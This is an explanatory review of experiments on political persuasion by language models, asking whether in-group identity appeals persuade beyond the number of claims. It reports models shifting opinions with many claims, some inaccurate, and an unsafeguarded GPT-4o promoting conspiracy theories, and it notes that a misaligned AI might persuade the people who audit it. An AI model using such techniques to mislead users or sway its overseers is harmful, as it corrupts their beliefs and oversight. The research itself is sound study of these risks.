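# Do identity appeals add persuasive power beyond information in language model persuasion?

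## Identity appeals, information and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift a person's political opinions in a conversation of about ten minutes. Researchers have tried to find out which part of the conversation causes the shift. One possible cause is information, because a model can produce facts (or statements that look like facts) far faster than a human opponent can. Another is identity appeals, in which a model presents itself, or the policy it argues for, as belonging to the person's own side.

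Suppose a model argues for a carbon tax to a conservative reader who opposes it. In one conversation, it lists ten facts about what such taxes have done to emissions, what they cost a household and how governments have returned the revenue. In another, it writes as a fellow conservative who came to support the tax because it leaves decisions to markets instead of regulators. Either approach might persuade the reader. It is harder to tell whether ten facts from a fellow conservative would persuade the reader more than the same ten facts from a writer who states no political identity.

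An *identity appeal* is any part of a message that tries to persuade by invoking the reader's group, such as a party, religion, class or region. An *in-group signal* is an identity appeal that presents the speaker, or the position argued for, as belonging to that group. "I'm a conservative too" is an in-group signal. "Farming families like yours will lose the most from another decade of drought" is an identity appeal but not an in-group signal, because it names the reader's group without presenting the speaker or the position as part of it.

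A *claim* is a statement that someone could check, whether it turns out to be true or false. *Information density* is the number of claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Despite its name, the measure isn't adjusted for length, so a model can raise it just by writing more. The largest set of counts comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 466,769 claims, an average of 5.6 per conversation. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The total includes the roughly one-fifth of claims that a version of GPT-4o with web search rated as inaccurate.

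*Personalization* means giving the model data about the reader so that it can adapt its message. The data need not concern identity. In their most elaborate version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's opinion and reasons, along with age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them. Some of these details, such as party, place a reader in a group, but others, such as trust in AI, hardly do.

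This bears on AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that a judge who could not find them alone can still reach the right verdict. But human judges have ties to parties, churches and home towns. If an in-group signal sways them beyond what the evidence does, a debater can benefit from using it whether or not its side is true. The concern extends beyond elections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) include the people who audit AI systems among those whom a system with misaligned objectives might persuade.

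### Four techniques that people run together

Public discussion of "targeted" AI persuasion tends to treat four techniques as one, though they have little in common except that each is suspected of exploiting who the reader is.

A model can speak as a member of the group either openly ("as a lifelong conservative, I used to hate this idea") or only by sounding like one. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested the second approach, which they called *partisan role-play*. They instructed GPT-4 to write in the language and with the beliefs of an American party, without overt party cues. Readers had to infer the speaker's party from the prose and often got it wrong, so instructing a model to speak as a member does not ensure that readers believe a member is speaking.

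A model can also say that the group endorses the policy, as in "the party conference voted for this last year", whatever identity the model itself claims. One of the eight strategies in the *Levers* experiments comes close to this. Hackenburg and colleagues used a "norms" prompt that told the model to show that other people agree, especially similar or important others. A model could follow this prompt by citing the reader's own group, but it could do so just as well by citing doctors or a majority of the whole country, so results for the norms prompt are only loose evidence about identity appeals.

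Appeals to values are harder to classify. *Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds. For the carbon tax, that might be "people should pay for the damage they do". This sentence may well appeal to a conservative reader, but it names no group, and a progressive could agree with it. Adding "we conservatives have always believed that" to the front makes it an in-group signal as well. An experiment on moral reframing may include many sentences with such signals or none, depending on what the model wrote.

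Personalization is furthest from identity, although newspapers probably worry about it most. A model that knows a reader is worried about heating bills will write about heating bills, and it need not mention any group to do so. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write "microtargeted" messages based on what participants had said at the start of a survey. They deliberately designed these messages to carry no explicit group cues, so they did not test appeals such as "I'm a conservative too".

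These distinctions matter when someone cites a null result. A finding that giving the model personal data barely helped does not show that identifying the speaker as a fellow partisan or citing a party endorsement would also barely help, so those effects need separate experiments.

### A sentence that is both signal and claim

Even with careful definitions, some sentences are both identity appeals and information. An example is "most Conservative voters support this". For a Conservative reader, it is an in-group signal because it presents the policy as one their own side supports. It is also a checkable claim, since a pollster could test it. A program that counts checkable claims would presumably include it, and any persuasive effect it had would then be attributed to information.

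In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) reserves the term "persuasive information" for facts and arguments designed to move an attitude in a particular direction. He excludes *group cues*, which are messages about which groups support which positions. Under his definition the polling sentence is a cue even though it reports a fact, whereas a claim count would treat it as information. He admits that the distinction can blur because real messages contain elements of both.

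Neither scheme is wrong, so it seems best to count the sentence as both information and an identity appeal, then test which part of it persuades readers. The test is to compare it with the same sentence without the word "Conservative". "Most voters support this" is just as checkable and appeals to a majority just as much, but it doesn't name a group. If Conservative readers change their views more when the word is included, the extra change comes from naming the group.

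The extra movement could come from reasonable inference rather than tribal reflex. Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes group cues as a heuristic by which people work out their own view of a policy from what others like them, or unlike them, think of it. This is a reasonable shortcut for a busy voter, since people with similar interests and values have in effect already done some of the reading. An appeal can therefore count as an identity appeal whether or not the reader is foolish to be moved by it.

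### Two predictions from political psychology

One tradition expects identity to govern what people accept. It includes the similarity principle, an old finding in social psychology that people are more easily persuaded by those they see as similar to themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues based their role-play experiment on this principle. They expected a model writing in the style of the reader's own party to be more persuasive because it resembled the reader, and also because the party's language carries its values and so would morally reframe the argument.

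The other part is the theory of motivated reasoning. Coppock, a critic of the theory, summarises it this way: people want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions, and when the second wish dominates, they bend new evidence to fit. Taber and Lodge, who brought the theory into political science in 2006, wrote that people are "often unable to escape the pull of their prior attitudes and beliefs". The mechanism is counterarguing, in which a reader who meets facts that contradict a strongly held view starts to compose replies. Argyle and colleagues note that this can shrink, cancel or even reverse the effect of the facts. A reversal, which leaves the reader further from the message than before, is called backlash.

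According to this tradition, the conservative would look for flaws in the ten bare facts about the carbon tax, but would consider the same facts if they came from a fellow conservative.

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of randomized trials that backlash is rare to nonexistent and that nearly everyone moves a little in the direction of the information, even information they dislike. "Parallel" refers to two lines on a graph, one for each camp, that start far apart and rise or fall together. He gave Yale Alumni Magazine the example of evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. Supporters and opponents can both come to favour the policy more after seeing it, and they will still disagree. The movements are small, around five percentage points for an opinion article or a video advertisement, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten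 days.

One of his experiments shows the pattern and also a difficulty. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave people an article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax, while a control group read nothing. They then measured support for the tax on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Republicans moved towards the flat tax by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. On average, both parties moved in the same direction in both samples, so there was no backlash. Coppock takes this as clear evidence for parallel movement.

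But Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples, and the article identified its author as a Republican. In the online sample, the gap between the parties is 0.59 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 (calculated from the published standard errors), which is larger than chance would readily explain. Among the professionals, the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap might come from the party label, or from Republicans having more sympathy for flat taxes to begin with. Coppock thinks most of the effect came from the arguments, because Paul was contrasting his plan with those of rival Republicans. He may well be right, but the experiment can't test this because nobody read the same article under a different name.

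The two traditions also conflict less directly than the titles suggest. Coppock's thesis covers persuasive information, and he sets group cues aside because he thinks they are powerful. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican respondents usually like it more and Democratic respondents like it less. Argyle and colleagues read his result as holding only where there are no strong cues about the sender's identity. So he predicts that ten facts will move the conservative about as far as they move anyone else, but his thesis doesn't cover what a fellow conservative would add to them. The disagreement is over whether the facts need an in-group messenger to work at all.

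### How the experiments measure persuasion

Most studies of persuasion by language models use a similar randomized experiment, and the *Levers* experiments are typical. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a random issue and asked them to rate their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, then explain their opinion in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned whether the participant would talk to a persuading model and, if so, which model and with what instructions. The conversation could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, the participant rated the same statements again.

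A control group answers the same questions without meeting a persuader. Some researchers have the control group talk about something else, so that any effect of simply talking to a machine isn't counted as persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with expert human persuaders, for example, their control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion between the people who talked with the persuader and the control group. Suppose average support for the carbon tax starts at 40 in both groups. After the conversations, it is 50 in the first group and 41 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 9 points rather than 10, because support in the control group rose by a point without any persuasion. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, such as age, party or stubbornness, so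 the persuader is the only systematic difference between them.

Measuring people's opinions before the persuasion attempt lets researchers estimate its effect more precisely with the same number of participants. People's answers afterwards depend mostly on their initial opinions, so adjusting for those opinions removes much of the variation in the answers.

Points on this scale measure average agreement, not how many people changed their minds. An effect of 9 could mean that everyone's support for the tax rose by 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 90 points and the rest didn't move. For comparison, the average condition in the *Levers* experiments produced an effect of 9.4 points.

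Randomization supports causal claims only about the comparison that the experimenter randomized. Coppock illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a conservative uncle comes to Thanksgiving dinner and argues offensively for a wall on the Mexican border, using half-remembered statistics. In Coppock's invented figures, the group cue lowers a progressive relative's support for the wall from 2 to 1 out of 100, while the information raises support for other spending on border security from 20 to 25. Affection for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. A researcher who randomized the uncle's attendance would learn its total effect but could not separate the effects of his politics, his statistics and his manners.

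### What a fair test needs

For the same reason, a fair test of an identity appeal has to measure the effect of adding the appeal while the number of claims stays fixed. Write $E(n, s)$ for the persuasive effect of a message with $n$ claims, where $s$ is 1 if the message carries an in-group signal and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is

$$E(n, 1) - E(n, 0),$$

with the same $n$ on both sides. The two traditions are easy to tell apart in this notation. If hostile readers reject facts until one of their own delivers them, $E(10, 0)$ should be near zero or below it for the conservative reader, and the gap between signal and no signal should widen as $n$ grows, because the signal makes every additional fact more acceptable. If people take in facts regardless of the messenger, $E(10, 0)$ should already be positive, and the signal should add the same amount (perhaps nothing) however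 many facts come with it.

Most experiments compare prompts instead. They tell one model to use moral reframing, for example, and another to be as persuasive as it can, and then measure which one persuades people more. This is a good test of the prompts but a poor test of identity appeals, because a prompt changes the whole conversation, including how many claims the model makes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when they told it to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

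An illustration with invented claim counts shows what can go wrong. Let the model make ten claims under a plain prompt. Under an identity prompt it spends some of its sentences on being a fellow conservative and makes only six. Let each claim be worth 0.3 points, which is the slope that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated across their prompts. The plain conversation then gets 3.0 points from its claims and the identity conversation gets 1.8, so the identity prompt starts 1.2 points behind:

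$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect of the signal} - 0.3 \times 4.$$

On these numbers, if the two prompts are equally persuasive, the identity signal added 1.2 points, just enough to offset the four missing claims, but the researcher will report that identity made no difference. If the identity prompt trails by half a point, the signal still added 0.7 points. The signal added nothing only if the identity prompt trails by the full 1.2 points.

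The correction relies on the estimate of 0.3 points per claim, which is an association between prompts, and there are reasons to doubt that it is causal. For example, elite debaters who made 54% more claims after coaching did not become significantly more persuasive in the later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. If each claim adds only 0.1 points, the handicap in the illustration falls to 0.4 points, and if claims add nothing, a level result needs no correction. An uncorrected comparison can also overstate the effect of identity appeals. If an identity prompt led the model to cite polls of Conservative voters, it would add claims, and some of its apparent success would be due to information.

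A hidden gain of 1.2 points is not negligible, since it is an eighth of the average effect in the *Levers* experiments. Argyle and colleagues describe their design as well powered to detect differences of 2 points or more, so a gain of 1.2 could easily go undetected in samples of that size, even with the claims held equal.

The cleanest way to hold the facts equal is to write the message once and then add the identity signal. One version can introduce ten facts with "As a conservative, I find the following persuasive", and the other can introduce the same ten with "As someone who follows energy policy, I find the following persuasive". The second speaker should be neutral because a difference between a conservative speaker and a progressive one could come entirely from conservatives discounting the progressive's message.

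Live conversation makes this harder because the model composes its replies as it goes. The experimenter can instruct the model to make a set number of claims and check afterwards that it did. Adjusting for the claim count statistically after the experiment works less well, because a talkative or sceptical participant may draw out more claims and may also be easier or harder to persuade. Conversations with equal claim counts under two different prompts may therefore involve different kinds of people.

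## Tests of whether the number of claims causes the persuasion

The *Levers* figure of 0.3 points per claim comes from comparing prompts, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make the replies longer, more confident and more expert in tone. To test whether the claims themselves persuade, researchers have to vary the number of claims in some other way and see whether persuasion changes too.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and later revised. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. About 16,000 of the conversations were about political opinions and the rest were about donations to charity. In the political experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and gave the usual ratings before and after.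 Nobody told the participants which they were talking to.

The researchers went to some trouble to find good human opponents, and offered all but the random laypeople prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
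| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people over four rounds | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions; chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the model would have written in their place | 9.7 |

The models beat every human group by 4.1 to 8.2 points. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that opponents reject facts unless they come from a member of their own social group, which no model was.

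### Holding the model to human length and speed

Models differ from debaters in many ways, so the gap alone doesn't explain why the models won. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the models won because they wrote more, and faster. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a condition that held the models to human message length and speed.

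Delaying the replies was easy, but models keep only loosely to a word limit, so the researchers steered the average length instead of each message. Every day they reset the length they asked for. If $E$ is the debaters' mean length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's mean so far and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected, the new target was

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

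If the goal is 50 words and the model has averaged 56 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the second half is $(50 - 28)/0.5 = 44$ words, which would bring the overall average back to 50. In the experiment, the constrained models ended up at 55 words per message with a delay of 92 seconds.

Under these limits, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). The constrained models tied with the coached debaters. Their conversations had as many turns as those of the unconstrained models, so shorter conversations can't explain the smaller effect.

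Participants also rated their partners afterwards. Ratings of argument strength and of how much the participant had learned fell most, each by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit worked mainly by removing information.

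Their other evidence comes from 13 conditions in the first two experiments, covering both people and language models. They plotted each condition's average persuasive effect against its average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale where every doubling counts the same. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions ($R^2 = 0.89$), and the fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the language models alone. When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

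### What else the limit removed

The limit cut other content along with the claims. Average message length times average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unconstrained models and 350 for the constrained ones. Words fell by about 82% and claims by about 68%, so the constrained models made more claims per hundred words. The rest of the text, which might have included sympathy, anecdotes or talk of shared loyalties, must have shrunk even more than the claims did. If the unconstrained models were making identity appeals, the limit would have cut those too.

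The experiment had no condition in which the model kept the length and speed of its responses but made only 12 claims. Such a condition would settle whether the number of claims causes the persuasion. The participants' ratings help only a little, because people who have just changed their minds may well decide that the arguments were strong. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that high ratings in their donation experiment may reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

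The researchers could at least test one rival explanation from earlier work, which had suggested that models are more persuasive because they express more conviction. In these conversations, the models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' persuasive advantage.

They also asked the human persuaders about their approach. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and the models still outperformed them by 6.0 points. This is evidence against the idea that people would have outperformed the models if they had relied less on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, perhaps to suit their partner,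 so the comparison isn't randomized. Appealing to someone's values also isn't the same as appealing to their group. The models all had instructions to persuade with information, so none of them tried an identity strategy in the political experiments.

Coaching is a second way to change the number of claims. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the increase should add about 0.5 points of persuasion. The measured gain was 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it was not significant and is compatible with both 0.5 and zero. The result is too imprecise to support or weaken the claim explanation.

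The tie between the coached debaters and the constrained models is harder to explain by the number of claims. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained models made about 12 and did no better. If each claim adds 0.3 points, the models should have won by about 2.2 points. If each doubling of claims adds the same amount, they should have won by about 3.6, based on the persuasion lost when claims fell from 37 to 12. The measured difference was zero, with an interval extending to only 1.6 points in the models' favour. The debaters seem either to have gained more from each claim, perhaps because they chose better ones, or to have had some other advantage that a claim count doesn't measure.

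The result is also consistent with a smaller effect per claim. When the number of claims fell from 37 to 12, persuasion fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. At that rate, the constrained models should have led by only 1.2 points, which is within the interval. The figure of 0.3 comes from a different experiment, and claim counts are hard to compare across experiments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for example, a chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the *Levers* experiments, despite using the same persuasion prompt and a subset of the same issues. A newer model is the most likely reason, but nobody has compared the newer and older models under controlled conditions.

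### Shorter replies that persuade as well

Other researchers have cut the number of claims without finding a loss of persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. In one condition, they told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the replies from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief in the theory fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and by 10.9 with the long ones.

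The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing 8.5 claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, so a null result was likely even if the claims mattered. But after adjustment for initial belief, the short replies were 2.7 points more persuasive, not less persuasive as the claim explanation predicts. The interval ran from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more. A loss of 2.6 points therefore looks unlikely, at least for conspiracy theories.

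GPT-4o rated the strategies in each conversation's first message. The short replies scored only slightly lower on facts and evidence but much lower on rapport and common ground, which includes looking for shared values. Common ground is at best a loose stand-in for identity appeals, because it need not involve a shared group. Still, the short replies contained much less social material, and the effect survived. By contrast, a prompt that barred evidence and reasoned argument cut the effect by about two-thirds. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

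Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on the right counterevidence rather than the volume of facts. This can be reconciled with the length and speed limit. A model that has to drop a third of its claims can keep the best ones, but one that has to drop two-thirds, along with most of its explanations, will probably lose some that mattered.

A larger experiment casts doubt on whether asking models for facts generally makes them more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the information prompt that had done best in the *Levers* experiments with a plain instruction to persuade. Their first study measured how many of its 12,988 participants took the model's side of an issue. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the models raised that share by 19.6 percentage points with the information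 prompt and 21.0 with the plain one. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The information prompt made little difference for three of the four models, but it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, lowering its effect across the two issues from 17.1 points to 12.7.

The three flat results don't show that claims fail to persuade, because a model that already argues with facts may not add many more when told to. The GPT-4.1 result is harder to explain this way. If the prompt raised GPT-4.1's claim count, as it did GPT-4o's in the *Levers* experiments, then more claims went with less persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the value of the information prompt depends on the model, which makes it hard to treat the prompt as a simple way to control how much information a model gives.

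Longer messages do seem to be more persuasive when the reader is another model. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) capped the length of a model's messages and found that longer ones usually changed other models' answers more often. But longer messages also have room for more claims, so this result doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of claims. The experiment also included no human participants.

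### Whether the claims have to be true

Participants in the expert comparison were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 conditions, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the number of claims causes the persuasion, whether or not the claims are true.

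In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Persuasive models are often less accurate, and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that took part in this research, suggests this may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using less reliable ones.

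Conspiracy theories make a good test because a model can be instructed to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it debunked it. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects could be explained by chance in both experiments, even though a fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

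These two experiments also provide a little evidence on the effect of length. The version without safeguards wrote about 820 words per conversation and the standard version about 1,250, but both made about 13 substantive, checkable claims and were about equally persuasive. If length caused the persuasion, the standard version should have been more persuasive. The models and the samples both differed, so this is suggestive at most.

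In a third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, at 11.0 points, but promotion dropped to 4.6. The average number of substantive claims hardly changed, at 12.0 per conversation across the promoting and debunking conditions together. Part of the drop came from the model not doing as it was told. In about 15% of the promoting conversations it declined to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But even where the model did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of the effect that the standard version had. (The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and treat it as exploratory.)

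So about a third of the effect disappeared with little change in the overall number of claims, probably because claims differ in how strongly they support a conclusion. Readers may not be able to tell an invented document from a real one, but the invented document makes a much better case for chemtrails than anything a truthful model can find, even though each counts as one claim. Most of what the models said when promoting a theory was accurate, but they could still mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

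### Three reasons why the number might matter

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why the number of claims might cause some of the persuasion, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument the reader is receptive to. Or the reader might take the number of claims itself as a sign that the position is probably right.

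The second possibility is easy to put in numbers. If each claim independently has a chance $q$ of being the one that works on a given reader, the chance that at least one of $n$ claims works is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q = 0.1$ (an invented figure), the chance is 41% with five claims, 72% with 12 and 98% with 37. Going from five to 12 claims adds 31 percentage points, while adding another 25 claims adds only 26.

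Deleting the weakest half of a model's claims could help distinguish these explanations. If every claim adds to the case, the persuasive effect should fall, but by less than half. If readers need only one argument that suits them, the effect should hardly change as long as that argument remains. If readers are persuaded by the number of claims, the effect should fall even though the deleted claims had no value as arguments. The short replies in *Just the Facts* come close to this experiment and best fit the second explanation, but the comparison was imprecise and the model itself chose what to cut.

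The third explanation would make the contrast between information and identity less clear. A conservative who skims most of ten facts about a carbon tax and concludes that the writer must know the subject is using a shortcut, as is one who trusts the writer for being a fellow conservative. Both judge the argument by a sign of its quality instead of working through it. The experiments would then show that the first shortcut works well, but not that people had weighed the evidence. They would also leave open whether the second shortcut adds anything to the first.

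How long the effects lasted provides some indirect evidence, because opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster. If the models' long, rapid messages left people little time to think of objections, their effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the political experiments rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

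The models thus kept about 14% of their effect and the human persuaders about 5%, so there is no sign that the models' effect faded faster. But the human persuaders' remaining effect could be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.9 points, which makes both percentages very rough. The follow-up is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that readers went by the number of claims. It also limits how much the whole effect matters, since even the models' effect had mostly faded by then.

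## Experiments that tailor arguments to the reader

If readers need only one argument that suits them, a model that knows something about the reader should find that argument sooner. In the earlier illustration, if personal data raised each claim's chance of working from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five claims works would rise from 41% to 67%. With 37 claims, the data would hardly matter, because at least one claim would almost always work without it. On this view, tailoring should help most when the message is short.

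To find out whether it helps, researchers give the same model the same task with and without data about the reader. Everyone answers the same survey questions first. For a random half of the participants, the answers go to the model, and for the other half (the "generic" condition) they don't. The gain from personalization is the difference between the two persuasive effects:

$$G = E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{no data}}.$$

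This gain covers every use the model makes of the data, from choosing simpler words for someone who left school early to mentioning the reader's party. In a conversation, $G$ leaves out whatever the generic model learns from the participant's replies. For example, a participant who objects to the cost of a policy reveals a concern the model can address, whether or not it has survey data.

### What the models knew in the *Levers* experiments

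Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in all three of their *Levers* studies, but the models had much less information about participants in the first study than in the other two. In Study 1, the researchers added the participant's opinion score and written reasons to the model's prompt and told the model to tailor its replies. The model had no information about the participant's party, religion, class or region unless the participant mentioned it.

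In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers used the full list of personal details, including party, ideology and trust in AI. In Study 2, they fine-tuned (further trained) open Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1. Roughly half were personalized, so the training data included some of this information. They also built a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o trained to score candidate replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. In personalized conversations, the reward model also received the participant's details.

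The persuading model was probably given the participant's party too. The methods section of Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint lists prompting as a form of personalization only for Study 1. But the supplement to the later version includes a passage for the prompts in Studies 2 and 3 that lists the participant's age, gender, party, strength of party support and ideology, among other things. The passage doesn't instruct the model to appeal to any of them.

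Across all methods and studies, using personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect of generic arguments. At 0.3 points per claim, that is about the same as the effect of adding one and a half claims.

| Study and data | Models | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: opinion and reasons | Open models with the researchers' own chat training | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
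| 1: opinion and reasons | Models with their developers' chat training | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1: opinion and reasons | GPT-4o, in a second conversation | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2: full list | Llama | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2: full list | Llama with reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2: full list | Llama, fine-tuned | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2: full list | Llama, fine-tuned, with reward model | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
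| 2: full list | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2: full list | The same three with reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3: full list | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3: full list | The same four with reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

None of the estimates exceeds one point, although several intervals extend beyond it. Among the Llama models, the gain was about 0.9 points with the reward model and no more than 0.25 without it, which could mean that choosing among candidates makes better use of the data. But this pattern could easily be chance, because in Study 3 the gain was smaller with the reward model than without it.

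The pooled figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, and the published standard errors imply that 48% of the weight comes from Study 1, where the models had no party or demographic data. The same method gives a gain of 0.36 points for Study 1 alone and 0.49 for Studies 2 and 3 together (0.20 to 0.78). The extra details in Studies 2 and 3 would then account for about 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The studies used different models, so this isn't a randomized comparison. Still, there is no sign that giving a model the reader's party made it much more persuasive when it already had their opinion and reasons.

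### From party data to identity appeals

A model told that a participant supports Labour can write "Labour voters like you", or it can use the information without mentioning their party, by talking about wages first.

If a share $s$ of the personalized conversations contained an identity appeal that added $g$ points, and the data made no other difference, the measured gain would be $s \times g$. The upper end of the interval for Studies 2 and 3 is 0.78 points. If half of the conversations contained an identity appeal, the appeal could have added up to about 1.6 points. If only one in ten did, it could have added almost 8. The small gain can't set a limit on the power of identity appeals until someone counts how often the models made them.

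Some of the conversations came closer to a direct test because the researchers assigned persuasion strategies and personalization independently. In Studies 2 and 3, about half of the models given the "norms" prompt therefore also had the participant's details. This prompt told the model to begin by "establishing shared community membership" and then to describe how others in that community might see the issue. A model that followed it with a Labour supporter would almost certainly signal a shared group identity, though not necessarily a party one.

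About 2,000 participants talked to a model given both the norms prompt and their personal details, and about as many talked to one given the norms prompt alone. The published personalization estimates average over all eight prompts, so a gain of 2.4 points confined to the norms prompt would appear as only 0.3 points. Anyone could use the public data to compare the two norms-prompt groups separately, and judging by the precision of the other estimates, this comparison could reliably detect a gain of about 1.4 points. Even then, the number of claims might differ between the two groups.

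### Tailored messages that don't mention the reader's group

Personal data should help a model more in a single message than in a conversation, where even a generic model can learn about its reader. Argyle and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American adults in May 2024. One was about immigration (1,862 participants) and the other about how far the government should restrict teachers from bringing their own social and political views into the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position. If a participant had none, it argued either in a random direction or for more immigration.

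One group read a generic message, and another read a message that GPT-4 had tailored using a long list of personal details, including religion, race, income, occupation, city, party and ideology. The models in Study 1 of *Levers* had far less information about group membership. But GPT-4 had to leave out explicit group cues, so it could tailor a message to a churchgoing Republican but could not identify the reader as one.

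The generic and tailored messages were about equally persuasive. Most treatments moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with a control group that read or talked about board games. The pattern was similar for willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position. The researchers also found no significant difference between the treatments among people who began with liberal, conservative or neutral views, when each group was analyzed separately.

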